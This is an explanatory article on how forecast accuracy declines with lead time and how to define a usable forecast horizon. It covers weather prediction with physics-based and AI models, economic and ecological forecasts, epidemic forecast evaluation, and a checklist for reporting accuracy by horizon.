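A correlation of 0.6 means something different for a smoother forecast, such as an ensemble mean. If the forecast has the ideal amplitude, this correlation gives a skill of 0.36, and any positive correlation beats climatology. The ensemble mean falls to 0.6 on day 10 and the control on day 8, but this doesn't show that the ensemble mean's day-10 charts are as detailed as the control's day-8 charts.

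Centres also track stricter thresholds, and how far ahead the weather counts as predictable depends on which threshold is used. ECMWF's main score for its control forecast is the lead time at which the anomaly correlation drops below 0.8. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) tracks both 0.8 and 0.6 in *GEFS Anomaly Correlation Coefficient (2017–2024)*. For probabilistic forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km above Europe, ECMWF uses a threshold of 25% CRPS skill. In 2024, skill stayed above that level to an average lead time of more than ten days.

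### Why low errors can come with weak storms

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two cities, and will lower the pressure by 20 hPa in the one it hits. A forecast of the full drop in one city has a squared error of 0 in both cities if it is right and 400 in both if it is wrong, an average of 200. A forecast of a 10 hPa drop in both cities always has a squared error of 100. The second forecast has the lower RMSE, 10 hPa compared with 14, but it predicts a weak storm in both cities, which will never occur.

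An ensemble mean does this automatically. If the ensemble is well calibrated, reality behaves like one more member drawn at random. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a single member and the outcome. The part that all members share then has a variance of $\rho s_o^2$, and averaging many members leaves only that part. The mean of a large ensemble therefore has

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\rho}, \qquad \frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{mean}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{member}}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2(1-\rho)}} = 0.71$$

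In ECMWF's forecasts for July 2023 to June 2024, the ensemble mean had the same anomaly correlation for the 500 hPa height on day 9 as an individual member had on day 7. When a member's correlation is 0.6, the ensemble mean's is 0.77. Averaging raises the correlation because it removes the small, unpredictable features and keeps the large ones. Reducing the amplitude of the whole map uniformly would not have raised it, because anomaly correlation ignores such changes.

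An AI model trained to minimise squared error tends towards the average of the possible outcomes, as an ensemble mean does, because that average has the lowest expected squared error. Haiden and colleagues found that the anomaly correlations of GraphCast and AIFS Single, ECMWF's own AI model, lie between those of the ensemble mean and the physics-based control. The AI models led the control by about a third of a day. Some of that lead probably comes from smoother fields and some from better prediction, and anomaly correlation alone can't separate the two.

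Comparing how much the forecasts and observations vary helps show whether the forecasts have been smoothed. In Haiden's five-day forecasts from the physics-based model, the anomalies varied 97% as much as the observed ones in the Midwest and 93% as much in Siberia. Minimising squared error would require smoothing them further, to about 88% and 76%. In Siberia, this would reduce the RMSE by only about 3%. For full-amplitude forecasts with a correlation of 0.6, the reduction would be 11%. Because correlation falls with lead time, the incentive to smooth grows.

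AIFS Single predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based model, by the equivalent of about half a day of lead time, but makes the storms too weak. The same is true of NOAA's AI model, AIGFS, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. Squared error is one likely cause of the weak storms. Another is that these models learn from data on a grid too coarse to represent the most intense storms.

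Intensity scores also change with lead time. After about four days, AIFS Single has the lower average error in central pressure, partly because storms in the physics-based model stay too intense for too long. But an emergency planner who saw only that average could miss that the AI model still underestimates the strongest storms. The October 2026 study of record-breaking weather found the same trade-off between false alarms and missed extremes.

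### What probabilistic AI models changed

Newer AI weather models produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. Some use diffusion, which turns random noise into a plausible weather map step by step. One of these, GenCast, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, level and lead time (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*).

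ECMWF's AIFS ENS instead learns from a version of the CRPS. For an ensemble of $M$ members $x_i$ and an outcome $y$, one common form of the score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|$$

The first term rewards members for being close to the outcome, and the second rewards them for differing from each other. In one of the two cities the storm threatens, the pressure will drop by either 0 or 20 hPa. Two members that both forecast 10 always score 10, while two members drawn at random from 0 and 20 score 5 on average, which is better because lower scores are better. Smoothing each member no longer improves the score, so individual forecasts can still contain realistic storms at long horizons, even though their average becomes smoother.

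ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, became operational on 1 July 2025. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that ECMWF's two AI systems typically reduce medium-range errors by 5–15%. For precipitation, a reduction of about 10% was equivalent to half a day to a day of extra lead time. ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports gains of up to 20% for AIFS ENS on some measures and a grid spacing of 31 km, compared with 9 km for the physics-based ensemble. The coarser grid still limits local detail.

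The CRPS, when applied separately at each grid point, also can't detect an ensemble member whose values are plausible at every point but don't fit together as a map. The second version of AIFS ENS, which ECMWF introduced on 12 May 2026, adds a multi-scale loss, which also scores the forecasts at several spatial scales during training.

NOAA's results are similar. *Development of Operational Verification Capability for the NOAA Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System* (Shi, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) reports a statistically significant improvement in the AI system's anomaly correlation over GFS. NOAA says that its AI ensemble extends forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours beyond that of its physics-based ensemble (FOX Weather, *NOAA launches 3 new AI-driven global forecasting models*). A combined ensemble of 31 members from each consistently does better than either alone (NOAA, *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS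 Operational Verification*), which suggests that their errors partly differ.

### Is two weeks the limit?

In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used high-resolution physics-based models to estimate how much more accurate starting data could improve forecasts. They put the practical limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about ten days. Cutting the initial error to a tenth would extend that limit by up to five days, but would help much less with small features such as thunderstorms.

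A recent experiment seemed to go much further. With GraphCast, researchers can calculate how any change in a forecast's starting conditions would alter its later error. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, used this to adjust the starting conditions of twice-daily forecasts for 2020 until each forecast matched later weather as closely as possible. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and skill lasted beyond 30 days.

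No forecaster could have made these corrections at the time, because they require knowing the later weather. They also partly compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the corrected starting points to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error reduction peaked at 21% after four days. Some of the corrections therefore improved the description of the atmosphere itself, but the 30-day result applies to GraphCast.

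AI models may also be unsuitable for testing the ultimate limit of predictability. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, made very small changes to the starting conditions in Pangu-Weather. In physics-based models, such changes grow extremely fast at first, so successive improvements in the starting data bring smaller and smaller gains. Pangu-Weather did not reproduce this growth, which would wrongly imply that predictability is unlimited. With errors as large as those in today's starting data, it behaved much more like the physics-based models. The experiments are therefore good reason to expect further gains from better starting data, but they don't overturn the two-week estimate.

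### Averaging over space and time

A forecaster can also extend the useful range by predicting something less specific, such as rainfall over a region instead of a town. Li and Stechmann (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of the Effects of Space Averaging and Time Averaging*, measured how much this helps in GFS forecasts. They centred each time window on the target date so that earlier days, which are easier to forecast, were balanced by later, harder ones.

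| Rainfall forecast, three days ahead | Correlation, averaged over the globe |
|---|---|
| One day, circle 100 km across | about 0.5 |
| Six days, circle 100 km across | about 0.6 |
| One day, circle 450 km across | about 0.6 |
| One day, circle 1,350 km across | about 0.8 |

Averaging over a wider area helped much more than averaging over a longer period. Li and Stechmann found the same at nearly all locations for rainfall and temperature when they compared averaging over a 900 km circle with averaging over two days. Coastlines were the main exception for temperature.

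They explain the weak effect of time averaging with the first-order autoregressive process. Let $T_d$ be its decorrelation time, a measure of how long its memory lasts. Averaging over a window of length $T_w$ lengthens this to approximately

$$\overline{T}_d \approx T_d + \tfrac{1}{3}T_w$$

Averaging over two days raises a decorrelation time of 3.8 days to only about 4.5 days. The averaged series looks much smoother, but half of each window lies beyond the target date, where the forecast is worse. Averaging over an area doesn't bring in days after the target date, and errors in different places partly cancel.

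The rainfall results cover only three and a half months of 2019 and use GFS's own estimate of current conditions as the truth. A check against satellite rainfall data gave similar main results. The raw correlations for temperature seven days ahead were above 0.9, but they include the seasonal cycle and were lower once Li and Stechmann removed it. A high correlation for a 1,350 km circle, about twice the area of Texas, also doesn't help a farmer decide whether to harvest on a given day.

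### Growth and inflation

For economic growth and inflation, the natural baseline is the unconditional mean, the economic counterpart of climatology. Diebold and Kilian (2001), in *Measuring predictability*, define the predictability of a series by comparing the expected loss of a forecast $h$ periods ahead with that of a forecast for a much longer horizon $k$:

$$P(h,k) = 1 - \frac{E[L(e_h)]}{E[L(e_k)]}$$

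Here $e_h$ is the forecast error at horizon $h$ and $L$ is the loss, such as the squared error. If the series returns to a stable mean and $k$ is very long, the second forecast is that mean. With squared error, $P$ is then the usual skill score relative to the mean.

For a first-order autoregressive process, $P$ equals $\phi^{2h}$. If quarterly growth has a $\phi$ of 0.3, the best forecast has a squared error 9% lower than a forecast of the mean one quarter ahead, and less than 1% lower two quarters ahead. Inflation is usually more persistent. With a $\phi$ of 0.8, the reduction is 64% after one quarter, 17% after four and 3% after eight.

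Breitung and Knüppel (2021), in *How far can we forecast?*, test when real forecasts reach this point. Their starting point is the Diebold–Mariano test, with each quarter's difference in loss equal to

$$d_t = (o_t - \bar o)^2 - (f_t - o_t)^2$$

The usual threshold of 1.96 doesn't apply because a good forecaster with no information would forecast the mean. Both losses would then be nearly equal, so their differences and the variance in the denominator of the test would be close to zero. Breitung and Knüppel therefore modify the test and add a second one for whether the forecast contains any information beyond the mean. This is a separate question because a forecast can contain information and still have a higher loss than the mean if it varies too much.

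The tests showed that forecasts of major economic variables collected by the survey firm Consensus Economics were barely informative beyond two to four quarters ahead. This fits Pohle's earlier finding that discrimination in the Bank of England's forecasts falls towards zero at longer horizons. A growth forecast for two years ahead may therefore be little more than the long-run average, even if it comes from a detailed model.

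The limit isn't exact, because a correlation below about 0.2 over 100 independent quarters would not be statistically significant even if it reflected a small amount of real information. The long-run mean can also change. A mean estimated from decades of low inflation would have been a poor baseline when inflation surged in 2021 and 2022, and a forecaster who recognised the change early could have beaten that mean for much longer than a year.

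### Lakes and plankton

Ecologists have studied the same question using the term "ecological forecast horizon". *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the distance over which useful forecasts are possible. This distance can be in time, in space or between related species. The user must choose the threshold for a useful forecast.

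Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008), in *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, kept a food web in constant laboratory conditions, without weather or seasons, and sampled it twice a week for more than 2,300 days. The species' abundances still varied by several orders of magnitude. Their Lyapunov exponents were positive, which indicates chaos, and they were predictable only 15 to 30 days ahead.

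*What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?* (Olsson et al., 2025) evaluated probabilistic forecasts for seven US lakes, made 1 to 30 days ahead in 2023. Only 10 of 29 models outperformed the baselines for water temperature, and 6 of 15 for dissolved oxygen. Skill for water temperature declined with horizon, and models that used air temperature generally did best. Those models depend on weather forecasts for later days, so some of the decline comes from errors in those forecasts. Skill was highest in lakes where conditions departed most from the historical record, because the baselines performed poorly there.

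### Why the curves have different shapes

| Series | Approximate horizon | What ends there |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa height | 8–10 days | Anomaly correlation of at least 0.6 |
| Plankton in constant conditions | 15–30 days | Predictability of species numbers |
| COVID-19 cases, Germany and Poland | 1–2 weeks | A meaningful advantage over persistence |
| Major economic variables | 2–4 quarters | A clear advantage over the long-run mean |

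The horizons in the table don't show which fields are harder to forecast, because each is based on a different test. A two-quarter economic forecast is also only two steps ahead in quarterly data, while a ten-day weather forecast spans many cycles of storm growth and decay.

Weather forecasts start with small errors because meteorologists observe current conditions well and know the physical laws that govern the next few hours. ECMWF collects about 800 million observations a day and uses 60 million of them in its physics-based system. In the 2020 forecasts, the error after one day was only about 5% of the error after ten. Atmospheric instabilities then made the error grow, so most of the loss in accuracy came after the first day.

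Economists know less about the present than weather forecasters do. Statistical offices publish growth figures weeks after a quarter ends and often revise them, so even the current quarter needs a forecast. New shocks account for much of what happens in the next quarter. Accuracy therefore falls fastest at short horizons, as in an autoregressive series with a low $\phi$, and better data on the present would extend the forecast horizon less than in weather forecasting.

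Errors in an epidemic's forecast growth rate compound, and during a wave the resulting errors may be far from any limit. Temperature errors level off because the climate keeps temperatures within a fairly narrow range. Weather forecasters can also fall back on that range once their information runs out, while forecasters of a new epidemic have no similarly dependable fallback.

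## Measuring accuracy by horizon and finding the usable limit

The limits reported for weather, epidemics and economies come from different tests, so none of them shows how far ahead another forecast can be trusted. To find that limit, an evaluator has to score each horizon separately and keep everything else the same.

### Scoring each horizon separately

The evaluator picks a series of forecast origins, usually one a week, and collects forecasts for every horizon from each origin. NFIDD's *Evaluating real-world outbreak forecasts*, a forecasting course session, uses such forecasts from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The data cover 19 models that forecast weekly hospital admissions between November 2024 and July 2025, for the current week and the next three.

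Collecting forecasts at every horizon from every origin separates the effect of horizon from the effect of the epidemic's stage. In *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts*, Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017) instead used six versions of an epidemic model to forecast the rest of the 2013–14 influenza season from each successive week. When they ranked the versions at each step, the best one early in the season could lose its lead later. But later origins also leave less of the season to forecast, so either the shorter horizon or the stage of the epidemic could have changed the ranking.

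At each origin, the model and the baseline should use only the data published by then. The hub makes this possible by storing each version of the data with its date. The outcomes should come from a later version, after most revisions. NFIDD scores all forecasts against the version of 9 July 2025, which leaves months for revisions to the winter weeks but only days for the last weeks of June. Scoring each week against the version published a fixed time later, such as eight weeks, would allow every week the same time for revisions.

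Every horizon should also be scored on the same target dates. Suppose forecasts are made weekly from week 1 to week 10. The one-week forecasts cover weeks 2 to 11, and the four-week forecasts cover weeks 5 to 14. If an epidemic takes off in week 12, it affects only the four-week score, and accuracy seems to fall faster with horizon than it really does. Scoring both horizons on weeks 5 to 11 removes this difference.

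The baselines need a score at each horizon too. The hub has a flat baseline (persistence), which repeats the latest value, and a seasonal one (climatology), which is based on the same time of year since 2022. The seasonal baseline has a worse average WIS over all horizons, 130 against 60, but it could still be better at longer horizons because persistence loses accuracy faster than climatology.

The evaluator should calculate correlations within each place and then average them, since pooling places of different sizes can inflate the result. Each point on the curve needs a confidence interval, for example from a block bootstrap that keeps all horizons and places together. To test whether accuracy falls between two horizons, the evaluator should calculate a confidence interval for the difference between their scores, since difficult weeks affect both.

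### What one average hides

NFIDD's course first averages each model's WIS over all the forecasts it submitted, then warns that the resulting ranking is unreliable. The model with the lowest average, 7.6, had forecast only two of the four horizons, in 11 of the 34 weeks. The hub's combined forecast covered all four horizons in 33 weeks and averaged 41.2.

Averages can mislead even when no forecasts are missing. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tests language models by having them read a report on a simulated world and forecast what will happen in it. It replays each world 1,000 times with different random numbers to get the distribution of possible outcomes. The excess score is a forecast's expected score minus the score of that distribution. It leaves out the randomness that no forecaster could predict, although a perfect excess of zero may be out of reach because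 the report omits some details of the world.

In one of the worlds, a city simulator, models forecast quantities such as population and traffic. The baseline adds the changes seen in other cities to the current value. The table compares this baseline with one of the 24 models, using excess CRPS divided by a fixed scale for each city and quantity.

| Game years ahead | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Baseline | Model's error compared with the baseline's |
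|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 28% lower |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 11% lower |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 5% higher |
| 10 | 0.052 | 0.042 | 24% higher |
| All horizons | 0.037 | 0.037 | about equal |

The model is clearly better than the baseline at three years and clearly worse at ten, but averaging over all horizons hides this and makes the model look no better than the baseline.

The models' scores on yes-or-no questions about the same cities did not get worse with horizon, but Lee and colleagues attribute this to a change in which questions were included. They asked the same 25 questions at every horizon but kept only those with a true probability between 5% and 95% in the main set. A disaster that is very unlikely within three years may be fairly likely within ten, so the ten-year set contained different questions from the three-year set.

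### Ways to state a limit

The usable limit is the longest horizon at which forecasts still meet a stated requirement. Different requirements give very different limits for the same forecasts. The best forecasts of the earlier autoregressive series with $\phi = 0.9$ illustrate this, assuming the observations have a standard deviation of 20 admissions and the errors are normally distributed.

| Requirement | Last week that meets it |
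|---|---|
| Lower RMSE than climatology | No limit |
| Lower RMSE than persistence | No limit |
| $r$ of at least 0.6 | 4 |
| $r$ of at least 0.5 | 6 |
| $r$ significantly above zero in 52 independent pairs | 12 |
| RMSE of at most 10 admissions | 1 |
| RMSE of at most 18 admissions | 7 |
| Nine in ten errors within 20 admissions | 2 |
| 90% intervals contain at least 80% of outcomes, if they widen correctly | No limit |
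| The same, if they keep their one-week width | 1 |

In theory, the skill of the best forecast over climatology is $\phi^{2h}$, which stays positive even when it is too small to matter. Evaluators find the horizon at which they can no longer distinguish skill from zero, and this depends on how much data they have. With 520 independent pairs instead of 52, the limit based on a significant correlation would move from 12 weeks to 23 for the same forecasts.

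A correlation threshold is easy to compare across studies, but correlation does not measure bias or how many patients the forecast is off by. An error tolerance is more useful for a decision if it specifies how often errors may exceed it. In this example, requiring an RMSE of at most 20 admissions would not limit the forecast horizon, while requiring nine in ten errors to stay within 20 admissions limits it to two weeks.

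Coverage can fail while the central forecast is still useful. Outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated 75th percentile about a quarter of the time. In a strategy game that Lee and colleagues used as another simulated world, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56% of the time at 150 turns ahead. For historical measles cases in US states, the figure was 82% at 20 weeks. The models' upper percentiles were too low at every horizon tested, so a planner who needed a safe upper level could not have relied on them.

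For most decisions, the usable limit should be the last horizon before the forecasts first fail any requirement that matters to the user. The errors should be within a tolerance set in advance and smaller than those of the best simple baseline. If the user relies on prediction intervals, their coverage should be adequate too. A cautious user can also require the upper end of the error's confidence interval to be within the tolerance. If the tolerance is 10 admissions, an RMSE of 9 with a confidence interval from 7 to 12 would then fail.

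### When the units change the trend

Lee and colleagues' epidemic simulations show that whether accuracy rises or falls with horizon can depend on the units. They simulated four populations of 5,000 people, which differed only in how easily the disease spread. The forecasting models read a report on the first 20 days and forecast how many more people would be infected by day 40 and by day 60. In the main test, 25%, 50% or 90% of the population was vaccinated on day 21.

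The researchers put the two horizons on one scale by dividing the excess CRPS by 200 people at day 40 and by 300 at day 60. These constants roughly match the range of likely outcomes at each horizon.

| Average over 23 models, with vaccination | Day 40 | Day 60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess CRPS, in people | 153 | 191 | 25% higher |
| Excess CRPS, normalised | 0.77 | 0.64 | 17% lower |
| Models with a worse score at day 60, in people | – | 19 | – |
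| Models with a worse score at day 60, normalised | – | 8 | – |

Both trends are correct. The forecast error, counted in people, was larger at day 60, but it grew by less than the 50% increase in the normalising constant. Someone ordering vaccines or beds needs the error in people. The normalised score better measures how well the models did given how uncertain the outcome was.

However, the normalised trend depends heavily on the ranges used as divisors, which the researchers rounded to one significant figure. Ranges of 240 and 260 people would also round to 200 and 300, but dividing by them would make the normalised error rise by 15%. Reporting the unrounded values would show whether the apparent improvement is real.

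A skill score calculated separately at each horizon avoids this problem because the constant cancels out. For these questions, the study's baseline uses the outcomes of the other simulated epidemics without vaccination. The models' excess error was 77% lower than the baseline's at day 40 and 74% lower at day 60. The baseline is weak because it ignores the vaccination, so the slight decline in skill is more informative than the high skill.

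Without vaccination, the average excess error fell in both units, from 272 to 245 people. A likely reason is that most of these epidemics were nearly over by day 60. In the fastest, the median number of new infections was 865 by day 40 and 866 by day 60. An epidemic's final size can be easier to forecast than its size partway through.

### Reading a published comparison

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Computation for Epidemic Prediction with Graph Neural Network by Model Hybridization*, report MAE, RMSE and correlation at up to 11 horizons. They compare several models, including ColaGNN, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2020, and EpiGNN, which adds estimates of each region's transmission risk, and combine these two into a new model. Three results from their tables show what a reader can learn from these scores and what is missing.

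#### US regions, five weeks ahead

| Model | RMSE | MAE | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiGNN | 898 | 544 | 0.781 |
| ColaGNN | 1,008 | 526 | 0.799 |

ColaGNN has a lower MAE but a higher RMSE than EpiGNN. The earlier table of patterns gives two likely causes, a few large misses or a difference in what the models report, and the training methods support the second. EpiGNN minimises squared error, which favours the mean, while ColaGNN minimises absolute error, which favours the median. The split is similar for individual US states, where ColaGNN has the lower MAE at all 11 horizons but EpiGNN has the lower RMSE at seven of them. In the regional data, however, EpiGNN is better on both measures from eight to 20 weeks, so the training methods don't explain every difference.

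The correlations also show that some of ColaGNN's error is correctable. RMSE can't be smaller than $s_o\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, where $s_o$ is the standard deviation of the test observations, so EpiGNN's RMSE of 898 and $r$ of 0.781 imply that $s_o$ is at most $898/\sqrt{1 - 0.781^2}$, or about 1,439. Since ColaGNN's $r$ is 0.799, the best straight-line correction fitted in hindsight would reduce its RMSE to 866 or less, at least 14% below its actual value.

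#### Australian COVID-19, 32 days ahead

EpiGNN and ColaGNN have almost the same correlation, at 0.983 and 0.984, but EpiGNN's RMSE is 828 and ColaGNN's is 430. By the same calculation, a straight-line correction in hindsight would reduce EpiGNN's RMSE to about 440 or less. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from EpiGNN's forecasts having the wrong level or amplitude. Kong and colleagues don't report the forecasts' bias or standard deviation, so a reader can't tell which.

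The high correlations are weak evidence of skill because they pool eight states and territories of very different sizes, and the series seems to change slowly. Kong and colleagues describe the data as daily new cases, but their mean of 539 per state per day would add up to 2.4 million cases over the 556 days. Australia had recorded only tens of thousands by August 2021, so the data are more likely a running count, such as active cases.

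Correlation and error disagreed sharply for another model in the same comparison, a simple autoregression that uses the same weights for every state. At 14 days, it had the highest correlation of the eight models, 0.996, but also the second-highest RMSE, 750. At 17 days, its correlation fell to 0.981, but its RMSE almost halved, to 406. At two days, the shortest horizon, its RMSE was 40, about a third of the new combined model's 116.

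#### ColaGNN on US regions, two to 32 weeks ahead

| Weeks ahead | $r$ | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.944 | 507 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 1,008 |
| 11 | 0.604 | 1,407 |
| 14 | 0.687 | 1,260 |
| 20 | 0.416 | 1,483 |
| 23 | 0.670 | 1,061 |
| 32 | 0.797 | 905 |

The forecasts get worse up to 20 weeks and then improve. The 32-week forecast correlates with the outcome as strongly as the five-week one and has a smaller error. Influenza can't be inherently easier to forecast at 32 weeks than at 20, because a forecast made 32 weeks ahead is still available 12 weeks later. If the target weeks were the same, reusing the 32-week forecast would have cut the 20-week RMSE from 1,483 to 905. The lower accuracy at 20 weeks therefore reflects a weakness in the model.

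Seasonality probably explains this. ColaGNN uses the latest 20 weeks of counts, without dates. For a forecast of early February made 20 weeks ahead, those counts run from early May to mid-September, when there is little influenza and the weeks look much alike. For a forecast made 32 weeks ahead, they run from mid-February to late June and include the end of the previous winter's epidemic. The model can then infer the time of year and predict the usual winter rise. The same information makes raw correlation level off in a seasonal series.

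Other results in the paper support this explanation:

- The simple autoregression also recovered, from a correlation of 0.51 at 14 weeks to 0.75 at 29, so the recovery doesn't depend on a graph network.
- When Kong and colleagues gave their combined model 30 weeks of past data instead of 20, its correlation at 15 weeks rose from 0.476 to 0.783 and its RMSE fell from 1,431 to 1,001. The longer input reached 44 weeks before the target instead of 34, far enough to include part of the previous winter for many target weeks.

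The evidence isn't conclusive. An LSTM, a neural network that processes the counts in sequence, used the same 20 weeks of data but showed no comparable recovery. Extending the combined model's input to 50 weeks lowered its correlation to 0.671. A better test would compare ColaGNN with each region's average for the same week of the year in the earlier seasons. If the recovery is seasonal, this baseline should do about as well as ColaGNN at 32 weeks, and ColaGNN's anomaly correlation should be close to zero.

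The usable limit also depends on how the reader treats the recovery in $r$ at longer horizons. With a threshold of 0.6 for $r$, ColaGNN passes at every tested horizon up to 14 weeks, fails at 17 and 20, and passes again from 23. Stopping at the first failure gives a limit of 14 weeks, while taking the last success gives 32. The limit appears shorter when judged by RMSE. At 11 weeks, RMSE is 1,407 and the standard deviation of the observed values is at most 1,439, so the forecasts were at best slightly better than always predicting the test-period mean. At 20 weeks they were worse than predicting that mean, provided the target weeks were nearly the same as for the five-week forecasts.

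#### What the comparison leaves out

Kong and colleagues include several statistical and neural models but neither persistence nor a seasonal average. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the accuracy at two weeks comes from repeating the latest count, or how much at 32 weeks comes from the seasonal pattern. The paper gives the standard deviation of each full data set (1,351 for the US regions) but not of the test period. Its formula for correlation pools all the forecasts, and the paper reports no correlations within regions.

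The tables also don't report uncertainty. All the results come from one split of the data, with the first 50% used for training, the next 20% for choosing settings and the last 30% for testing. For the US regions, the test period is about four and a half years, so it contains only four or five winters. The combined model's RMSE was 1,157 at 14 weeks but 1,431 at 15, and changing one setting, the number of filters, lowered the 15-week value by 14%. EpiGNN's RMSE advantage over ColaGNN at five weeks was only 11%, so a different setting or test period might have reversed it.

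### A reporting checklist

An evaluation of accuracy by horizon should report:

- **Timing:** the forecast origins, the target dates, how the horizons are numbered, and which version of the data the forecasts and the scoring used.
- **Sample:** the number of forecasts at each horizon, any that are missing, and how many separate epidemics or seasons they cover.
- **Errors:** MAE and RMSE in the original units, bias, and the standard deviations of the forecasts and of the test-period observations.
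- **Association:** correlation within each place, with and without the seasonal cycle.
- **Intervals:** WIS and coverage, if the forecasts are probabilistic.
- **Baselines:** persistence and a seasonal average, scored on the same dates at each horizon.
- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval for each score and for the differences that support the main conclusions.
- **Scaling:** the exact constants behind any normalised score.
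- **Limit:** the requirement chosen in advance, and the first horizon at which the forecasts failed it.
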